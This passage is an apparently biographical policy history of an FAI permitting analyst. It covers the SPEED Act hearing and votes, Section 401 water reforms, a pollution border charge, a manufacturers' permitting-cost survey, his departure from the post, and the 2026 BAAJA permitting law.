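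In *House Natural Resources Committee Holds Hearing on Another Ill-Conceived Permitting Reform Bill* (2025), Justin Pidot, a law professor and former general counsel of the Council on Environmental Quality, worried about the SPEED Act's cut-off for new research. He described a phosphate mine in Idaho whose owner wanted to expand it and dispose of toxic waste nearby. When the review began in 2003, nobody knew enough about the ground at the disposal site. Over the next three years, more than 50 boreholes provided the missing information, which led the agencies to adopt a better-engineered design. The SPEED Act would have allowed the drilling, but it would not have required the agencies to do it and would have barred them from delaying their decision to wait for the results. The hearing notes contain no reply from Hochman on this point.

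Hochman and the critics disagreed less about state reviews. Glicksman complained that the bill did not explain how an agency should decide whether a state review was good enough, and Legal Planet's article warned that agencies could use a perfunctory one to avoid NEPA. When Westerman asked the witnesses what they would change, Hochman said it would help to clarify when a state review can replace the federal one.

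Sarah Elfreth, a Maryland Democrat, said she wanted to support the bill but the details were not right yet. She asked Hochman, Harrell and Loris whether they had ever helped a company through a NEPA review. All three said no, and she advised them to talk to people who had. Glicksman had also answered no to a similar question from Tiffany earlier. Elfreth's criticism is partly fair in Hochman's case, because his evidence came from published studies and other people's stories. It casts more doubt on his grasp of practical detail than on his argument about lawsuits, which rests on court records.

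The most awkward questions for Hochman concerned wind and solar power. The Trump administration was stopping projects that had already been through review, and the Interior Department now required the secretary to sign off on new ones. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked whether developers should be able to finish fully permitted offshore wind farms that were months from completion. Harrell said yes. Hochman said only that he supported making it easier to bring new power to the grid.

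Susie Lee, a Nevada Democrat, cited a social media post by Hochman about the Interior Department's order and asked whether any text in the SPEED Act would override the order. He answered that legislation was the right response to administrations that keep reversing one another's treatment of energy sources, and that he would encourage Congress to work on it. When she asked again, he said the bill would add certainty to the NEPA process but not to permitting as a whole, which amounts to a no. Under the bill, a solar developer could get through a faster review and still be refused by the secretary.

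### Changes before the House vote

Several Democrats at the hearing made their support depend on solving this problem. Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island, whose district was waiting for the Revolution Wind project, said he wanted to be able to support the bill but needed the administration to change its behaviour. Adam Gray of California instead thought the bill fell short because agencies could still delay applications, and he asked Westerman for enforceable deadlines.

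Westerman negotiated with Golden and Gray during the autumn (Holland & Hart, *House Committee Advances SPEED Act*, 2025). The amended bill limited an administration's power to cancel approvals that a developer already held, a protection known as permitting certainty. The committee approved it 25 to 18 on 20 November. Brugger (2025) reported in *Natural Resources Committee approves NEPA overhaul* that Golden and Gray were the only Democrats in favour, although Westerman had tried to win over more. The other Democrats offered amendments to protect clean energy projects and public input, and environmental groups still opposed the bill.

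Permitting certainty then divided Republicans. Some conservatives who opposed offshore wind projects threatened to block the bill, and party leaders agreed to exempt actions the Trump administration had already taken against those projects. The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind and solar companies and had sent a letter of support for the September hearing, withdrew its backing. The concession weakened the part of the bill that came closest to answering Lee's question.

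The House passed the SPEED Act on 18 December 2025 by 221 votes to 196, with eleven Democrats in favour. *SPEED Act Passes House*, a summary by the law firm Foley Hoag, shows that the bill kept its rule on federal funding and that the final version set firm deadlines for agency decisions, much as Gray had asked. No source shows what part Hochman played in the bargaining after September.

In the floor debate, one member who wanted a bipartisan deal with the Senate said of the bill, "This is not the final draft", according to the Congressional Record. The Senate then referred the bill to its Committee on Environment and Public Works (CongressDocket, *Legislative hearing*, 2025).

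## Leading the FAI programme and leaving the post, late 2025 to December 2026

Hochman was publishing on subjects other than NEPA in the weeks before the House voted on the SPEED Act. Between November 2025 and March 2026, he and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) released work on state water approvals, a nuclear restart, a border charge on polluting imports and what permits cost manufacturers. By March, FAI had added energy to his title, which had mentioned only infrastructure the year before.

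### Water approvals and a nuclear restart

On 18 November 2025 the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) signed a coalition letter to congressional leaders and published it as *Support for Clean Water Act Section 401 Reforms* (2025). FAI lists it among Hochman's articles, though it was written on behalf of a broad group of energy interests. Section 401 governs state water certification. The September coalition letter had covered certification in a single demand, and the November letter went into its mechanics.

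A state has one year to decide. The signatories complained that states can take longer by calling an application incomplete, so the year never starts, or by denying it "without prejudice", so the company has to apply again and a new year begins. They wanted Congress to define a complete request as a written one with basic details of the applicant, the project and the expected discharge. Under their proposal, a state could then only grant, deny or waive certification. It could not reopen the conditions later, and only the federal government could enforce them.

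Their most contentious request was to limit states to considering the water quality effects of "point source discharges", meaning pollution from an identifiable outlet such as a pipe. That would stop a state from using a water permit to fight a pipeline over climate change. It could also stop a state from dealing with harm to a river, since a dam may do more damage by changing the flow than through its discharges.

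The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a similar limit on 15 January 2026. Tribes, some of which also issue certifications, objected in Earthjustice's *Tribal Comments on Proposed CWA Section 401 Regulations* that it would degrade water quality and reduce their role in administering the Clean Water Act. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *The Pendulum Swings Back* notes that the proposal revives much of a 2020 rule that the Biden administration replaced in 2023. Two reversals in six years are a good reason to seek legislation from Congress, whichever version of the rule one prefers.

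The day after the letter, Hochman published a Green Tape post about a $1 billion loan from the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, which he had campaigned to protect that spring. The loan was to help Constellation Energy restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a different reactor partly melted down in 1979. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Three Mile Island Readout* (2025), he called the restart "hugely symbolic" and noted that many local residents were celebrating. The loan was the office's first new one under the second Trump administration and, by his account, its first to address the growth in electricity demand from AI.

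### Power for data centres

The post is Hochman's main known text of this period on powering data centres. Microsoft had agreed to buy more than 800 megawatts from the plant. Hochman called such a deal between a technology firm and an energy developer "unthinkable just a few years ago". He added that the electricity would go into PJM, the grid that serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, rather than directly to Microsoft in a "behind-the-meter" arrangement. He said this would benefit ordinary customers and add to the reserve margin, the spare capacity that protects against blackouts.

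Customers benefit if Microsoft's data centres were going to draw on PJM anyway, because the restarted reactor then relieves a shortage. If the contract makes the new data centres possible, their demand uses up most of the extra supply and the reserve margin barely changes.

Hochman had written about the other arrangement in a 2024 memo on the rules for on-site gas plants, and in September 2025 he told Congress that permitting had to keep pace with the industry's needs. He seems to have had no fixed preference between the two. In each case he wanted whatever would get power to the computers soonest. He treated the computers' demand for power as a reason for reform, though a year later it had become the main argument against it.

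### The pollution border charge

On 9 March 2026 FAI published Hochman's *The Pollution Border Adjustment Mechanism*, which proposed a new kind of tariff. It starts from the tens of billions of dollars a year that American manufacturers spend to meet Clean Air Act limits on pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Many competitors in China and India avoid that expense and can sell for less. Hochman thought this had contributed to the decline of the American steel industry; about 90 per cent of Chinese steel production relies on coal-fired processes.

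The charge would work in four steps:

1. The government takes the existing Clean Air Act standards for an industry as its benchmark.
2. It estimates what a foreign producer would have to spend to meet them.
3. It charges that amount on the producer's goods when they enter the United States.
4. A producer that installs the pollution controls does not pay the charge.

Suppose a foreign steel mill has no pollution controls, and installing them would add $20 to the cost of each tonne. The mill can pay a charge of $20 a tonne at the American border, or it can install the controls and bear roughly the same cost at home. Either way it loses the advantage it had from polluting. If it sells only a small part of its steel to the United States, it will probably pay the charge, because the controls would raise the cost of every tonne while the charge applies only to exports to America. The charge should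 therefore do more to protect American producers than to clean the air abroad.

This is the border adjustment Hochman had supported as a student, but for sulphur and nitrogen pollution instead of carbon. He said he made the change because this pollution is "simpler to tie to domestic regulations" and less politically charged. The first reason is strong because the United States has no national carbon price, so a carbon charge at the border would have no domestic cost to match.

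A rival plan, the Foreign Pollution Fee Act of Republican senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham, avoids this by comparing the carbon emitted in making a foreign product with the carbon emitted in making its American equivalent. Resources for the Future's *Projected Effects of the Foreign Pollution Fee Act of 2025* modelled such a tariff and found that American imports would shift from China, Mexico and India towards exempt countries such as Japan and EU members. Hochman's charge might have a similar effect, with cleaner plants supplying America and dirtier ones selling elsewhere.

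The trade-off in his plan was that a mill could escape the charge entirely by installing equipment that removes sulphur from its exhaust but not carbon dioxide, which would do nothing about climate change. Some factories might switch from coal to gas, which contains little sulphur, and that may be why he expected the plan to help American energy exporters.

### *America on Hold*

Ten days later, on 19 March 2026, FAI and the National Association of Manufacturers, the country's largest manufacturing lobby, published *America on Hold*. The paper estimated that federal permitting costs manufacturers at least $7.9 billion a year, a figure that immediately made headlines.

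To estimate this cost, the analysts surveyed the association's members and received 187 responses. Companies gave the total cost of permitting a project, including consultants, lawyers and delay, and listed the permits it had needed. Most projects need several, so the analysts used a regression to estimate how much each kind adds to the total. They divided each project's cost in those proportions, averaged the results to get a cost per permit, and multiplied by the number of permits that manufacturers had obtained over ten years. For example, if a project needed an air permit and a water permit, cost $300,000 to permit, and air permits were estimated to add twice as much as water permits, they would attribute $200,000 to the air permit.

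The result is rough. The respondents belong to a group that lobbies for easier permits, and those with bad experiences had more reason to reply. The analysts used the mean cost per permit rather than the median, so a few very expensive projects can raise the total. Some of the counts are also guesses, including 550 of the 915 environmental reviews attributed to manufacturing, which were estimated from one agency's annual grant awards. The total includes the cost of work that any system of environmental protection would require, so reform could save only part of it. But it leaves out projects that companies never proposed. The National Association of Manufacturers' *$8 Billion a Year* puts the industry's contribution to the economy at $2.95 trillion a year, so the permitting cost is about a quarter of one per cent of that.

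The survey is more useful for showing which laws matter. Half the respondents ranked the air permit as their most burdensome approval, and 40 per cent said it took the longest. Among those who had needed approvals, 82 per cent had needed a water discharge permit. Only 22 per cent reported any direct effect from NEPA. A fifth of that group had been delayed a year or more, and most of those had waited over two years, but these figures probably represent seven and six companies respectively.

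This finding was awkward for Hochman, who had spent a year campaigning on NEPA. The Foundation for American Innovation and the National Association of Manufacturers responded by arguing that NEPA hurts manufacturers indirectly, through their electricity supply. Full impact statements for solar projects take almost five years on average from the first application, and those for transmission lines take 4.3 years from the agency's public notice, which comes later in the process. Companies also choose sites and funding to avoid a federal review. The argument is plausible, but it means the benefits of NEPA reform would reach most factories slowly, through the grid. The survey fits better with Hochman's 2023 essay, *It's Not Just NEPA*, and with his guide for the states, which issue most of these air and water permits.

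Some of the recommendations follow directly from the answers, such as easier permits for small equipment upgrades and quick renewals when nothing has changed, but others don't. Companies blamed delays mostly on back-and-forth over applications (46 per cent) and on agencies' workload (41 per cent). More staff would be an obvious response to the workload, but the eight-point agenda doesn't include it.

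Two of the eight points relate to arguments made at the SPEED Act hearing. One would allow injunctions under procedural laws such as NEPA only to prevent "specific, imminent and irreparable environmental harm". This high bar would still let judges stop the worst projects, which the SPEED Act as introduced did not. Another would limit the government's power to cancel permits and would compensate developers for unfair delays. Hochman had avoided that subject when Democrats pressed him about wind and solar in September.

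The agenda is also hard to reconcile with the border charge. Hochman had just credited the Clean Air Act with "enormous health benefits" and proposed making foreigners pay the same costs as Americans. *America on Hold* asks Congress for more "workable" limits on ozone and fine particles, both of which form partly from the pollutants he wanted to charge for. If Congress loosened the standards enough to cut American costs, the charge on imports would have to fall too.

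Hochman also wrote for larger publications, including the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and City Journal, according to his March 2026 profile. The Post had published his defence of nuclear subsidies in May 2025. The titles and dates of his articles for the other two are unknown.

### The handover to Emmet Penney

On 8 July 2026 FAI announced that Emmet Penney would direct the energy and infrastructure programme and that Hochman would become a non-resident senior fellow. Penney is a journalist by background who runs Nuclear Barbarians, a Substack and podcast. He was previously editor-in-chief of the newsletter Grid Brief and held a Robert Novak fellowship for reporting on the power grid. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Emmet Penney to Lead FAI's Energy & Infrastructure Program* (2026), he joined FAI as a senior fellow in early 2025 and had "anchored" the programme's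 policy and research since.

The two men therefore worked in the same small programme for more than a year. Penney concentrated on reforming nuclear regulation and on the case for building reactors as a fleet, but his work on permitting and the grid overlapped with Hochman's. They have no known joint articles or papers. Penney also became an adviser to FAI Action, a sister organisation with more freedom to lobby.

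FAI did not give a reason for the change or say where Hochman was going. His main employment since July 2026 is not publicly documented.

### BAAJA becomes law

Hochman had already left the post when a bipartisan group of senators released a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to Groetzinger (2026), *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands*, written for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposed the bill. Trump signed it on 3 December. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* calls it the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades.

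The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) divides the bill into twelve topics. Measured against that list, the requests that Hochman and FAI had made came out as follows:

| Request | Outcome in BAAJA |
|---|---|
| Narrower NEPA reviews and fewer lawsuits | Clarifies NEPA's scope and limits litigation |
| Faster approval of transmission lines | Promotes lines between regions and quicker grid connections |
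| Limits on state water certification | Changes section 401 |
| Protection against cancelled permits | Sets firm deadlines and limits agencies' powers, with remedies for developers |
| Easier air permits and new air quality standards | Not among the twelve topics |
| Border charge on pollution | Not among the twelve topics |

The bill's critics see the same overlap. Johnson (2026) attacked the bill in *Permitting the AI Bubble*, published in the climate newsletter Hill Heat. He matched the three demands of the September 2025 coalition letter to titles of BAAJA and concluded that the bill met them "exactly". Johnson called FAI a front group for Silicon Valley oligarchs and described the letter as the data-centre industry's list of demands.

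The two accounts agree on what the bill covers but disagree about whether it is good. Neither is neutral, since the Institute for Progress signed the letter too. "Exactly" is too strong, because a title of the bill can address a demand without fully granting it. The letter also had seventeen signatories, and others claim some credit for the result. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, announced on 2 October that the Senate deal closely followed its own blueprint.

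BAAJA is closer to the bargain Hochman sketched in July 2025, which traded transmission for NEPA reform, though he had expected the deal to pass as part of the highway bill. The largest gap is air permits, which manufacturers had named as their heaviest burden.

Support for the bill did not follow the usual alliances. Gearino and Lavelle (2026), in *Permitting Bill Clears Congress Amid Deep Divisions*, reported that clean energy and fossil fuel advocates both supported it, while many environmental groups warned of disaster. Unions supported the bill and tribal groups opposed it.

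Opponents of the bill focused on data centres. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans would oppose one near their home, up from 42 per cent a year earlier. Supporters replied that the bill makes data centres pay for the costs they impose on the grid, and some said it would not help data centres at all. Heatmap rejected both that claim and the idea that the bill was an unqualified gift to the industry. Hochman is not known to have commented publicly on BAAJA.
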